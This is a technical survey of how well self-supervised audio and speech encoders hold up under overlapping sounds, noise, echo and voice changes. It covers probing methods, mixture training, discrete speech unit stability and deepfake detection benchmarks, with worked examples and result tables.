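To prepare a ten-second clip, a program typically measures the energy in 128 frequency bands every hundredth of a second, producing a spectrogram about 1,024 columns wide and 128 rows high. It then cuts the spectrogram into 512 patches (64 × 8) of 16 by 16, each covering about 0.16 seconds and an eighth of the frequency bands. A mid-sized encoder turns each patch into 768 numbers, or 393,216 for the whole clip.

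Testers reduce the model's output to one list of 768 numbers, a step called pooling, by either averaging the patch features or taking the class token. In a street recording, a car may fill hundreds of patches, speech a few dozen and a dog's bark only three or four, yet the same 768 numbers have to represent all three sounds.

Suppose each clip has ten patches and each patch feature has two numbers. The first is 1 whenever an engine is running. The second is 1 for a bark, 0.1 for a smooth engine and 0.3 for a rattling one. An engine runs throughout every clip, and in two of the clips a dog barks during one patch.

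| Clip | Average of the second number | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth engine with bark | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| Smooth engine alone | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Rattling engine with bark | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Rattling engine alone | 0.30 | 0.3 |

No threshold on the average separates the clips with a bark from those without, because a rattling engine alone has a higher average than a smooth engine with a bark. The first number is 1 in every clip, so it can't separate them either. The highest value separates them easily. A probe on a real encoder may still find a combination that works, because the encoder has many more numbers and its class token is a learned mixture instead of a plain average. But variation in longer sounds always makes a short sound harder to detect.

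### Reading the patches separately

Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, measured how much this matters. They froze six encoders of the same size, all trained by predicting hidden parts of spectrograms, and compared about ten ways of reading them. Their own method learns a set of prototypes, usually 20 per class. Each prototype *p* is a list of 768 entries that are either 1 or −1, and its score for a clip is

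*s* = max cos(*p*, *z*),

where *z* runs over all the patch features. A linear classifier then combines the prototypes' scores. A bark needs to match a prototype in only one patch, as with the highest values in the example.

The table shows average mAP over five tests in which a clip can have several labels.

| Encoder | Linear probe on class token | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| BEATs | 61.2 | 70.7 |
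| ASiT | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| EAT | 54.7 | 70.2 |
| SSLAM | 53.9 | 70.3 |
| Dasheng | 52.8 | 68.2 |
| Audio-MAE | 40.6 | 64.5 |

Prototypes raised the scores by 14.4 points on average and changed the ranking. ASiT fell from second place to last, and SSLAM rose from fourth to second. BEATs came first either way and the next two encoders were almost level, so Rauch and colleagues overstate the change a little when they describe the ranking as completely reshuffled.

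The prototype probe's greater capacity to learn explains little of its gain over a linear probe. On the small version of AudioSet, a linear probe on EAT's class token scored 17.3 mAP and a small neural network on the same token scored 20.6, while prototypes scored 31.7. The information was in the patch features, which the usual probe does not use.

One can check whether overlap is the cause by comparing this test with ESC-50, whose clips each have a single label. The raw scores use different metrics (accuracy and mAP), so the table also gives each score as a share of EAT's score after fine-tuning.

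| How EAT is read | ESC-50 accuracy | Share of fine-tuned score | Small AudioSet mAP | Share of fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on class token | 75.3 | 79% | 17.3 | 43% |
| One summary with learned weights for the patches | 89.8 | 94% | 26.1 | 65% |
| Prototypes | 86.8 | 91% | 31.7 | 79% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.9 | 100% | 40.2 | 100% |

The class token's performance dropped the most from ESC-50 to AudioSet. This learned summary beat prototypes on ESC-50 but did worse than them on AudioSet, as one would expect if a single summary represents several sounds poorly. However, AudioSet also has 527 classes to ESC-50's 50, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

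The problem also occurs when sounds don't overlap. On recordings of single spoken words, a linear probe on Audio-MAE's class token was 12.4% accurate, while prototypes were 79.5% accurate. Audio-MAE's class token was never trained to summarise its input.

Training on labels can make the class token more useful to a linear probe. After EAT had trained further on the full AudioSet with labels, the linear probe's score on the small version of AudioSet rose from 17.3 to 44.3 mAP, almost matching the 44.6 scored with prototypes. But the improvement was mostly limited to sounds like those in AudioSet. On one set of bird recordings, the same encoder scored 23.9 with the linear probe and 39.5 with prototypes.

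A small change to the probe can greatly change a score. *AudioFM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes with and without a step that first rescales the representation. On the small AudioSet, this step raised SSLAM from 0.9 to 18.2 mAP and EAT from 1.1 to 18.7. Probes can mislead in similar ways for image encoders.

### Training on mixtures

A better probe can't recover a sound that the encoder never represented. An encoder might represent overlapping sounds badly if it was trained on too few of them. *SSLAM* (Alex, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility for AudioSet, the dataset on which most general audio encoders are trained. Many AudioSet clips have several labels, but the labels often describe the same sound, such as "Music", "Classical music" and "Carnatic music".

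The researchers used AudioSet's hierarchy of classes to discard labels that were more general or more specific versions of another label. At most 42.5% of the clips then had two or more distinct sounds, and the share fell to 35.6% when they also discarded more distantly related labels. This count misses any sound that nobody labelled.

SSLAM creates more overlap by mixing clips during training. For each cell of the spectrogram, it keeps the louder of two clips:

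*S*(mixed) = max(*S*₁, *S*₂).

Keeping only the larger energy in each spectrogram cell gives a result close to what a microphone would record when one sound is much louder in that cell. If the two energies are 100 and 1, the true total is 101 and the program keeps 100. SSLAM mixes only half of each clip's duration, which worked better than mixing all of it.

The encoder trains by self-distillation with masking. The student receives the mixture with 80% of its patches hidden, while the teacher receives the two original clips separately. An added loss, called source retention, makes the student predict the average of the teacher's two outputs:

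*L* = mean of (*ŷ* − (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2)².

Here *ŷ* is the student's prediction for a hidden patch, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the teacher's outputs for that patch in each clip. Suppose one of the teacher's output values is 0.8 for a dog and 0.2 for a car. The target is 0.5, so a student that represents only the dog and predicts 0.8 has a squared error of 0.09.

Alex and colleagues trained an encoder on ordinary clips for ten epochs. They then trained it for five more, either on ordinary clips alone or with the full SSLAM method, in which half of each batch is mixed, so both versions had the same amount of training. The table gives their mAP on artificial soundscapes, grouped by the number of distinct sounds.

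| Distinct sounds | Linear probe, ordinary clips | Linear probe, SSLAM | Fine-tuned, ordinary clips | Fine-tuned, SSLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 61.5 | 60.6 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| 4–5 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| 6–7 | 45.8 | 53.2 | 69.5 | 71.9 |
| 8–9 | 53.5 | 58.7 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| 10–11 | 58.3 | 63.0 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| 12–13 | 61.6 | 66.1 | 80.7 | 82.2 |
| 14 or more | 66.7 | 69.7 | 78.1 | 79.4 |

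With a linear probe, SSLAM helped most on clips with six or more sounds and did slightly worse on clips with two or three. The difference was much smaller after fine-tuning. The rows are hard to compare because the clips come from two different collections. Also, when clips contain more sounds, each class occurs in more of them, which raises the mAP of even a random ranking.

The soundscapes are mixtures made by a program, which may favour an encoder trained on mixtures. On the small AudioSet, which contains real recordings, the linear probe's score rose from 13.9 to 16.9 mAP. On URBAN-SED, another artificial set, the score hardly changed, going from 71.3 to 71.4.

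An encoder trained only on mixed clips in the second stage scored 95.5% on ESC-50, compared with 96.2% when half of each batch was unmixed. Mixing without the source retention loss lowered the probe's score on clips with two or three sounds from 61.5 to 58.2, and adding that loss function recovered most of the drop. The complete SSLAM did about as well on ordinary tests as EAT, an earlier encoder of similar design. It scored 96.2% on ESC-50 to EAT's 95.9%, and 98.1% on spoken commands to EAT's 98.3%.

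The target in the source retention loss is still a blend of two sounds. Alex and colleagues also tried having the student produce several representations and assigning each to one of the two clips. After fine-tuning, this version scored 39.9 mAP on the small AudioSet, compared with 40.9 for SSLAM. They suspect that the representations of two sounds share too much to divide cleanly, for instance when both clips contain speech.

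*Self-Supervised Learning from Automatically Separated Sound Scenes* (2021) describes an older method that works in the opposite direction. A program splits real recordings into separate sounds, and an encoder is trained to match each recording with its parts. The separation didn't have to be good for the training to help.

The probe results complicate the case for training on mixtures. In tests by Rauch and colleagues, SSLAM and EAT performed almost equally when a prototype-based probe was applied to their patch features. The two encoders differ in more than mixing, so this comparison doesn't overturn the controlled result, but the gain from mixing would be more convincing if it also appeared with a better probe.

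### Noise, echo and two ears

An encoder can also fail on a single sound if the room changes it. Walls reflect sound, so a microphone picks up many delayed and weakened copies. Engineers describe a room by its impulse response *h*, which is what the microphone would record after one sharp click. For any other sound *x*, the recording is

*y*(*t*) = Σₖ *h*(*k*) × *x*(*t* − *k*).

If the impulse response *h* is 1 at step 0 and 0.5 at step 2, every sound returns at half strength two steps later. In a spectrogram, such echoes spread each sound into later patches, where it overlaps with the sounds that follow.

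Yuksel, van Gerven and van der Heijden (2025), in *General-purpose audio representation learning for real-world sound scenes*, trained encoders called GRAMs on sounds in simulated rooms. They used detailed 3D scans of 85 houses and created 1,000 scenes in each by randomly placing a listener, a sound and one or more noise sources. Each scene has separate impulse responses for the listener's two ears. During training, they placed AudioSet clips in scenes from 70 of the houses and added background noise. The encoder received 20% of the patches of the resulting two-channel spectrogram and learned to reconstruct the rest.

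For testing, Yuksel and colleagues placed clips from the HEAR tasks in the other 15 houses and called the result Nat-HEAR. Every encoder they tested did worse on Nat-HEAR than on the clean clips. GRAM-T, the transformer version of GRAM, had the smallest median drop, 11.0%. The table shows Nat-HEAR scores for some of the encoders, including PaSST, which learned from labels. PaSST's output did not suit the first task.

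| Encoder | Detecting sound events | Counting speakers | ESC-50 | Recognising emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 56.2 | 52.5 | 49.5 | 57.4 |
| MW-MAE | 82.7 | 64.4 | 70.8 | 58.9 |
| SSAM | 69.1 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 60.7 |
| GRAM-T | 86.0 | 65.2 | 72.7 | 53.8 |
| PaSST (supervised) | – | 52.1 | 89.7 | 49.9 |

GRAM-T was best at detecting events, but its lead in counting speakers was smaller than the variation between test runs. It was worse than several others at recognising emotion, and PaSST scored far higher than all the self-supervised encoders on ESC-50. A small drop in score between clean and noisy clips therefore doesn't guarantee the best result in noise.

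GRAM-T came close to the other models on the clean tasks after training on far fewer examples, about 5.8 million compared with 203 million for MW-MAE. This suggests that it learns efficiently, but the difference in training data makes the effect of the simulated rooms harder to isolate. *WavJEPA* (2025) offers a more direct comparison between two versions of a model that learns to predict representations from raw sound waves. The second version, trained on scenes with noise and echo, did better on almost all tasks, both clean and noisy.

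An encoder with two channels can represent where a sound comes from, which a single-channel encoder can hardly do. Tall, narrow patches that cover all frequencies at one moment were better than smaller blocks for locating sounds, but worse for recognising them. With the tall patches, GRAMs located speech more accurately than Spatial-AST, which was trained with location labels.

The simulated conditions are fairly mild. The main sound was always at least 5 decibels above the noise, or about three times as powerful, and echoes took at most half a second to fade by 60 decibels. Conditions in a church or railway station can be much harder. Yuksel and colleagues acknowledge that simulated rooms differ from real ones. Noise causes further problems for encoders that specialise in speech.

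### When sound and picture are both damaged

Some systems recognise events from video as well as sound, so a clear picture might make up for noisy audio. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) tests such systems with 15 kinds of damage that affect video and audio at once. The rain test adds drops to the video and the sound of heavy rain to the audio, and the crowd test adds shadows and loud voices. None of the 15 simulates a room's echo.

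They describe three of their models (AudioCLIP, ImageBind and Wav2CLIP) as self-supervised. AudioCLIP and Wav2CLIP build on CLIP, and ImageBind also links images with text, so all three depend on captions. CAV-MAE first learned from unlabelled video by matching sounds with pictures and filling in hidden patches, then trained on labelled data. The table shows accuracy at the most severe setting on VGGSound, a collection of short video clips in 309 classes.

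| Model | Clean | Damaged | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE | 65.5 | 35.5 | 54% |
| AudioCLIP | 26.8 | 11.1 | 42% |
| ImageBind | 28.2 | 10.3 | 36% |
| Wav2CLIP | 24.3 | 5.0 | 21% |

The three caption-based models chose classes by comparing clips with written class names, without training on VGGSound's labels, which helps explain their low scores on clean clips. The drops in their scores show that learning from several kinds of data doesn't ensure robustness, but they are weak evidence about encoders trained on sound alone.

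Maharana and colleagues also report an absolute measure of robustness, which is 1 minus one-hundredth of the drop in points. Wav2CLIP scores 0.98 on this measure for AudioSet, but only because its mAP was so low to begin with that falling from 3.1 to 1.7 is a drop of just 1.4 points. The share of its original score that a model keeps is more informative.

Damaging only the sound lowered CAV-MAE's accuracy from 65.5% to 50.5%, so the clean picture didn't fully compensate for the damaged sound. Damaging only the picture lowered accuracy to 56.0%. Damaging both lowered it by 30.0 points, more than the two separate losses combined.

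### Faults in the labels

The tests also contain errors, and missing labels matter most when sounds overlap. If a clip contains speech, a car and a dog but is labelled only "speech", a model that detects the dog is penalised. Suppose the two clips that a model ranks highest for "dog" both contain dogs, but only the second has the label. If no other clip has the label, the model's average precision for "dog" is 0.5 when it should be 1.

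Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AudioSet-R*, relabelled part of AudioSet automatically. One model described each clip, first in general and then with details of any voices and music. A second proposed labels from the description, and a third matched them to AudioSet's classes. CLAP, an audio model trained on captions, then removed labels that fitted the sound poorly. The new labels outnumber the originals, which average about 2.4 per training clip and 2.6 per test clip.

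The researchers fine-tuned two self-supervised encoders, SSAST and Audio-MAE, on each set of labels and tested them on both.

| Encoder | Training labels | mAP on original test labels | mAP on new test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSAST | original | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| SSAST | new | 24.7 | 29.9 |
| Audio-MAE | original | 34.1 | 31.2 |
| Audio-MAE | new | 29.2 | 34.3 |

Sun and colleagues take the improvement with matching new labels as evidence that those labels are better. For Audio-MAE, though, the improvement over the matching original labels is only 0.2 points. Labels written by models may also be easier to predict because they are more consistent, whether or not they are correct. The researchers compared some labels with those of human listeners, but the check was small and covered only clips of human sounds and musical instruments.

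The experiment does show how much the choice of labels affects a score. Audio-MAE's lead over SSAST was 8.8 points when both used the original labels and 4.4 when both used the new ones. The best encoders on the full AudioSet are less than a point apart, so label errors could easily change their order. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking Strong Supervision* that weak and noisy labels also limit the training of audio models that learn from tags and captions.

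### Do newer encoders remove the problem?

AudioFM, an encoder that Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, directly addresses part of this problem. Like AudioMosaic, it learns to match two partly hidden copies of a recording. It also predicts the feature of each hidden patch, and the prediction has to be closer to the teacher's feature for that patch than to features from the same position in other recordings. This trains the encoder to make individual patches informative, whereas AudioMosaic's loss compares only whole recordings.

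AudioFM's gains on the standard tests are small. It reaches 50.2 mAP on the full AudioSet, equal to the published scores of SSLAM and AudioMosaic, and 98.2% on ESC-50, compared with AudioMosaic's 97.5%. Li and colleagues could download only about 1.68 million AudioSet clips, fewer than earlier teams had, because YouTube videos disappear over time. On the test clips that remained, they measured 50.0 for the released version of SSLAM and 49.2 for that of AudioMosaic.

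AudioFM improves on SSLAM more under a linear probe than under fine-tuning. On the small AudioSet, a linear probe with rescaling scored 35.0 mAP on AudioFM, or 83% of its fine-tuned score of 42.3, compared with 18.2 on SSLAM, or 46% of 39.3. A better probe would therefore have much less additional information to find in AudioFM. AudioFM also marked when each sound occurs more accurately than the encoders it was compared with.

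The researchers also tested the encoders on RealDESED, a set of recordings from real homes. They trained a classifier on AudioSet and applied it unchanged to RealDESED, using 12 classes found in both collections. AudioFM scored 79.9 mAP, the highest of any encoder tested. But the RealDESED recordings have no clean counterparts, so the result can't show how much accuracy AudioFM loses to overlap, noise or echo.

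Li and colleagues say that severe distortion and changes of recording device need more testing. AudioFM converts every recording to one channel, which removes most of the information about where sounds come from. It could be tested with both a linear probe and prototypes, on Nat-HEAR and on the soundscapes that Alex and colleagues grouped by number of sounds. The results would show whether AudioFM represents difficult recordings better or only makes the information in its representations easier to extract.

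## Speech representations that change with noise

Noise and echo also affect speech encoders. The effect is easiest to measure when a system turns the encoder's output into a sequence of whole numbers, called units, that a language model can process like text. Mild noise can change many of these units even though people still understand every word. This is the reverse of the metamer problem, in which very different sounds produce the same response in a network.

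### From speech to units

HuBERT produces a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds of speech. To get units, developers use the k-means algorithm to sort the lists from many recordings into clusters, usually 50 to 1,000 of them. Each new list then gets the number of the cluster with the nearest centre. Developers also remove immediate repeats, so 7 7 7 30 30 becomes 7 30, and a drawn-out vowel takes up no more room than a short one.

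A language model can learn which units tend to follow which, and another network can turn units back into sound. Together they can generate or translate speech without using text. The same words should give nearly the same sequence of units whoever says them and wherever they are recorded. Otherwise the language model has to learn many different sequences for every word.

Xu and colleagues expect that training a model to predict discrete targets, as HuBERT does, will suppress redundant acoustic variation and preserve the sounds of speech. But clustering can also magnify the variation that remains. Suppose two cluster centres lie at 0 and 1 on a line. A value of 0.49 belongs to the first cluster and 0.51 to the second, so a change of 0.02 replaces one unit with another. Using more clusters creates more boundaries where this can happen.

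### Counting the changed units

The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by a length *N* makes long and short recordings comparable:

unit edit distance = 100 × edits / *N*.

Suppose somebody says "cat" in a fifth of a second, which gives ten units before the repeats are removed.

| Recording | All units | Without repeats |
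|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 12 47 47 47 5 88 88 31 31 | 12 47 5 88 31 |
| Mild noise | 12 12 47 63 63 5 88 88 90 90 | 12 47 63 5 88 90 |

Deleting 63 and replacing 90 with 31 restores the five-unit clean sequence. Two edits over five units give a unit edit distance of 40%. A recogniser that has learned that "cat" can end in either 31 or 90, and that a stray 63 means little, will still output "cat". Its word error rate, which counts edits to words instead of units, is then zero.

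Some studies set the divisor *N* to the length without repeats, and others to the full number of units, which would give 20% here. Studies also add different amounts of noise, so scores are comparable only within a study.

### Speed, pitch, echo and noise

Gat, Kreuk and colleagues (2022) introduced this measure in *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling* and applied it to HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. They altered recordings in four ways that leave the words intact, including adding background noise 5 to 15 decibels quieter than the speech and adding echo from simulated rooms. The table gives HuBERT's unit edit distances before and after a repair.

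| Change to the recording | 50 units | 50 units, repaired | 500 units | 500 units, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, by up to 20% | 39.6 | 26.9 | 50.6 | 36.5 |
| Pitch, by up to four semitones | 44.3 | 30.2 | 58.9 | 40.8 |
| Echo | 28.3 | 19.9 | 39.7 | 25.8 |
| Background noise | 29.7 | 24.7 | 36.5 | 27.5 |

Changing the speed or pitch altered the units more than noise did, even though removing repeated units should cancel much of the effect of speed. The distances also grew with the number of clusters for all three encoders.

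The repair leaves HuBERT unchanged and replaces k-means with a small network. The network receives HuBERT's output for an altered recording and learns to produce the units that k-means gave for the clean version. The two sequences may differ in length, so the training loss accounts for every possible alignment between them. After training, the small network provides the target units for training a new one. This takes a few hours on one graphics processor.

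A system that gave every sound the same unit would get the best possible edit distance, zero, so Gat and colleagues also tested whether a language model trained on the units could tell real words from invented ones, such as "brick" from "blick". With 200 units, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 70.7%. Training the encoder as well as the small network lowered the edit distance further but made the units worse at distinguishing speech sounds.

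In Spanish-to-English speech translation, the repaired units scored 15.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 13.1 for an earlier system that used k-means. The two systems used different versions of HuBERT, so the repair may not explain the whole gain.

### A vote between five branches

Many newer speech systems use supervised tokenisers, which are programs trained on transcripts to produce units. *StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the supervised tokenisers it tested were less stable than HuBERT with k-means, although training on transcripts might be expected to teach them to ignore noise. The supervised tokenisers also had far more units to choose from, which makes stability harder to achieve. An ordinary transcription loss depends only on the final text, so it doesn't penalise a unit that changes without altering a word.

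StableToken is also supervised. It starts from Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on transcribed audio, and represents each unit as 13 binary digits. Five parallel branches each propose all the digits, and a majority vote decides each digit separately. Suppose units had only three digits, the right unit was 101, and the branches proposed 111, 111, 001, 101 and 101. Three of the five proposals are wrong, and a vote between whole units would tie 111 with 101. Voting on each digit gives 101, because the first digit is 1 by four votes to one, the second is 0 by three to two, and the third is 1 unanimously.

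During training, a minority of the branches receive a noisy copy of the recording and the rest receive the clean one. An added loss pulls the branches together:

*L* = ⅕ Σ ‖*p*ᵢ − *p̄*‖².

Here *p*ᵢ is the output of branch *i* before rounding to binary digits, and *p̄* is the average over all five branches. The clean branches dominate the average, so the noisy ones learn to match them.

The table gives unit edit distances for two self-supervised systems, the most stable competing supervised system, and StableToken. R-Spin is a self-supervised encoder trained further on recordings with altered voices and added noise. "Coarser samples" means storing the sound with less numerical precision. The average also includes two other kinds of artificial noise.

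| Tokeniser | White noise | Coarser samples | Everyday noise | New everyday noise | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, 500 units | 26.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 20.2 |
| R-Spin | 21.6 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| S3 (supervised) | 35.4 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 24.6 | 26.2 |
| StableToken (supervised) | 12.9 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 10.2 |

Voting contributes less to this result than training does. With a single branch and no noise in training, the distance under white noise was 34.5. Using five branches reduced it to 30.8, adding noisy copies reduced it further to 24.8, and adding the loss that pulls the branches together reduced it to 12.9.

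Song and colleagues then connected the tokenisers to a language model and trained it to transcribe speech. The systems performed about equally on clean recordings. With unfamiliar noise as loud as the speech, the word error rate was 20.3% with StableToken and 29.9% with the baseline. On real recordings from CHiME-4, a test of speech in noisy places, StableToken's error rate was still 35.9%, compared with 51.1% for the next best.

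### Stable units and correct words

Reducing the number of units that noise changes does not always reduce the number of wrong words. In *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition*, Ashihara, Horiguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on units from WavLM and tried several ways of protecting it from noise. Its word error rate was 3.4% on clean speech. The table gives results for the same test sentences with noise mixed in.

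| Protection | Unit edit distance | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 18.6 |
| Correct the noisy units afterwards | 39.3 | 18.6 |
| Remove noise from the recording first | 48.7 | 15.1 |
| Retrain WavLM to output the clean units | 29.2 | 8.2 |

Correcting the units afterwards removed about two fifths of the edit distance but did not change the average word error rate. The recogniser could evidently already handle many of the units that were corrected, as in the example of "cat". Removing noise from the sound left more units wrong but fewer words wrong.

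Retraining WavLM worked best on both measures. It requires clean and noisy versions of the same recordings, but no transcripts. A recogniser that used WavLM's original output without converting it to units had an error rate of 11.0% on the noisy sentences, up from 1.5% on the clean ones. The encoder itself is therefore sensitive to noise, and clustering makes the problem worse.

### The same words in another voice

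Changing the speaker also changes the units. In *Content is What Remains*, Wagner, Thallinger and colleagues (2026) retrained HuBERT on recordings of many people saying the same sentences. Their method, PINT, pulls the representations of matching sentences and words together and pushes those of dissimilar words apart. It also trains the model to output phonemes, the basic sounds of the language, taken from transcripts. PINT treats recordings of pure noise as sentences with no words.

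The researchers compared PINT with HuBERT, WavLM and two reduced versions of PINT. The first column gives the share of speakers that a classifier could identify from the representation.

| Encoder | Speakers identified | Edit distance between speakers | Word error rate from units |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 93.1% | 22.8 | 21.4% |
| WavLM | 78.9% | 21.0 | 18.4% |
| PINT | 1.2% | 6.6 | 12.1% |
| PINT, synthetic voices only | 4.1% | 24.9 | 18.6% |
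| PINT, transcription loss only | 43.0% | 31.8 | 12.0% |

The last two rows show that training on synthetic voices removed nearly all information about the speaker but left units that varied more between speakers than HuBERT's did, and that the version with only a transcription loss had the least stable units but the lowest word error rate. Stable units are still useful for a language model that has to predict the next unit. PINT's units were easier to predict than HuBERT's and took up less space.

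HuBERT used 139 of its 200 units to represent unfamiliar noise, whereas PINT used only one. PINT also lost information that some systems need, and a classifier's accuracy at recognising emotion fell from 55.4% to 32.1%. HuBERT stores information about the speaker even in silent stretches, so removing all of that information is a drastic change. A system that has to recognise voices would need a different encoder.

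A tokeniser that resists noise can still be sensitive to a change of voice. In *NormToken*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared different people's recordings of the same sentences. StableToken's units varied about as much as those of the ordinary tokeniser the team started from. To reduce this variation, they use a second model that predicts the units from the text alone. Text contains no information about voice or speaking speed, so the predicted units can't depend on either. A new tokeniser then learns to produce these units from the recordings, and the cycle repeats.

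After four rounds, the edit distance between recordings of the same sentence fell by 82.7%. Speech generated from the new units was about as intelligible as before and sounded more like the intended speaker. The method used about 8,000 hours of transcribed speech, so it loses the main advantage of self-supervision. Zhang and colleagues did not test it in noise.

Unstable units also make recordings harder to search, because a program that looks for the unit sequence of a spoken word will miss it if the sequence has changed. *wav2tok 2.0* (2026) reports that HuBERT and WavLM are relatively inconsistent across utterances of the same term. The tokeniser in *BEST-STD2.0* (2025), trained with added noise, remained consistent in strong echo and in noise less than 5 decibels quieter than the speech, while units from k-means became much less consistent.

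### What varied training audio repairs

Audiobooks, lectures and telephone calls differ not only in noise but also in microphones, vocabulary and how carefully people speak. Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) studied these differences in *Robust wav2vec 2.0* by varying the unlabelled audio used for self-supervised training separately from the transcribed audio used for fine-tuning.

One experiment fine-tuned encoders on ten hours of transcribed TED talks and tested them on telephone calls. An encoder trained on talks and audiobooks had a word error rate of 29.7%. Adding unlabelled telephone calls to its training lowered the rate to 17.4%. With ten hours of transcribed calls as well, the rate was 10.8%. The unlabelled calls closed about two thirds of the gap between 29.7% and 10.8%. In larger experiments, they closed 66% to 73% of the gap.

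More audio alone does not explain this benefit. Hsu and colleagues also kept the total unlabelled audio at 450 hours and varied the mixture, again fine-tuning on TED talks but now testing on audiobooks. The error rate was 23.1% when all the unlabelled audio came from talks, 14.5% when half came from audiobooks, 14.2% when three quarters did, and 15.7% when all of it did. Some of the unlabelled audio apparently needs to resemble the transcribed audio too.

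More varied pre-training data also reduced errors on kinds of recording that were absent from training. Encoders fine-tuned on telephone calls had an error rate on European Parliament speeches of 22.4% when pre-trained on talks alone, 27.6% when pre-trained on audiobooks alone, and 16.9% when pre-trained on talks, audiobooks and calls together.

WavLM applies the same principle to noise by extending HuBERT's training with added noise and mixed utterances, according to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026). In *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation for Speech Enhancement and Robust Emotion Recognition* (2025), researchers trained emotion classifiers on clean speech and tested them in noise. They measured performance with macro F1, which weights every emotion equally and is 1 for perfect answers.

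| Speech level relative to noise | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 decibels louder | 0.422 | 0.502 | 0.555 |
| Equal | 0.191 | 0.311 | 0.410 |
| 5 decibels quieter | 0.136 | 0.233 | 0.287 |

With noise as loud as the speech, WavLM did about as well as HuBERT did with noise ten times weaker. WavLM's training on noisy speech may explain this, but the two encoders also differ in other ways.

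### What it leaves

WavLM still lost almost half its score between the easiest and hardest conditions. Its units are also unstable, with a distance of 65.7 on noisy sentences. In tests by Wagner and colleagues, it spread pure noise over 191 of its 200 units, even more than HuBERT. Training an encoder to recover speech from noise does not require it to represent all noise the same way.

Unlabelled audio also can't replace transcripts of the kind of speech a model must recognise. Hsu and colleagues trained a large encoder on unlabelled audiobooks, telephone calls and short read sentences. After fine-tuning on transcribed audiobooks, it had a word error rate of 9.8% on a standard telephone test. Fine-tuning instead on about a third as many hours of transcribed calls halved the error rate to 4.9%.

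*A comparative analysis of pretrained Wav2Vec XLSR-53 and Whisper-Small models*, a 2026 study of Telugu, tested both models on noisy recordings from three collections. The self-supervised XLSR-53 had a word error rate of 19.6%, and Whisper-Small had 14.0%. XLSR-53 was slightly better on one of the collections. Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio may explain its overall lead, but the models also differ in design.

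### Comparisons with listeners

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested British listeners, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper on speech recorded with and without face masks, in artificial noise and in pub noise. The listeners did better than wav2vec 2.0. The largest Whisper model beat the listeners in most conditions but only matched them in pub noise.

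The University of Zurich reports that people tended to write grammatical fragments when they missed something, while wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions. Whisper was more likely to write a complete sentence, filling the gaps with wrong information. A person checking transcripts would notice gibberish more easily than a plausible but wrong sentence, so Whisper's errors may be more troublesome even though it makes fewer of them.

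Human performance on noisy speech varies between groups of listeners. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Aldholmi (2026) played Arabic sentences in noise ten times as powerful as the speech. Blind listeners got 85% of the words right, sighted listeners with normal hearing 60%, and listeners with hearing loss 25%. Whisper got 55%. The study did not test any self-supervised encoders.

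People and encoders also react differently to the speed of speech. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) describes a pilot with 15 English sentences played at speeds from a quarter of normal to twice normal. Both listeners and a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 did worse as speech got faster, but when it got slower, the listeners lost much less accuracy than the recogniser. Fifteen sentences are too few for a precise comparison, but the result fits the large changes in units that Gat and colleagues found when they altered the speed.

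### Detecting synthetic speech

A detector of synthetic speech may need the fine acoustic detail that a transcription system can ignore. In *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026) compared 20 self-supervised speech and audio models as the basis for such detectors. They froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on a collection of real and synthetic speech from 2019.

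The table gives equal error rates, where guessing would result in 50%. The damaged recordings come from the same 2019 collection, with added babble 10 decibels quieter than the speech and an added echo that takes six seconds to fade, as in a cathedral. The last column is for Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of fakes that circulated in 2024.

| Encoder | 2019 collection | Damaged recordings | Fakes from 2024 |
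|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 2.0 | 9.4 | 45.4 |
| UniSpeech-SAT | 2.0 | 9.6 | 49.8 |
| WavLM Large | 2.3 | 12.1 | 49.7 |
| HuBERT Large | 2.8 | 13.1 | 53.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 4.7 | 32.9 | 57.0 |
| DeCoAR 2.0 | 7.6 | 22.1 | 49.8 |
| TERA | 9.1 | 57.6 | 54.3 |

Noise and echo more than quadrupled the error of even the best encoders. Ali and colleagues conclude that encoders trained to reconstruct sound degrade sharply, while those trained to pick out or predict the right target remain resilient. TERA, which reconstructs altered spectrograms, fits this conclusion. But DeCoAR 2.0 also learns by reconstruction, and its error rose by 14.5 points, about half the increase for wav2vec 2.0 Base, which learns to pick out the right target.

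The size and variety of the training data may matter more. XLS-R is related to wav2vec 2.0 Base but was trained on more than 400,000 hours of speech in many languages, compared with 960 hours of English audiobooks for Base. Its error on damaged recordings was less than a third of Base's. XLS-R is also a larger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the data.

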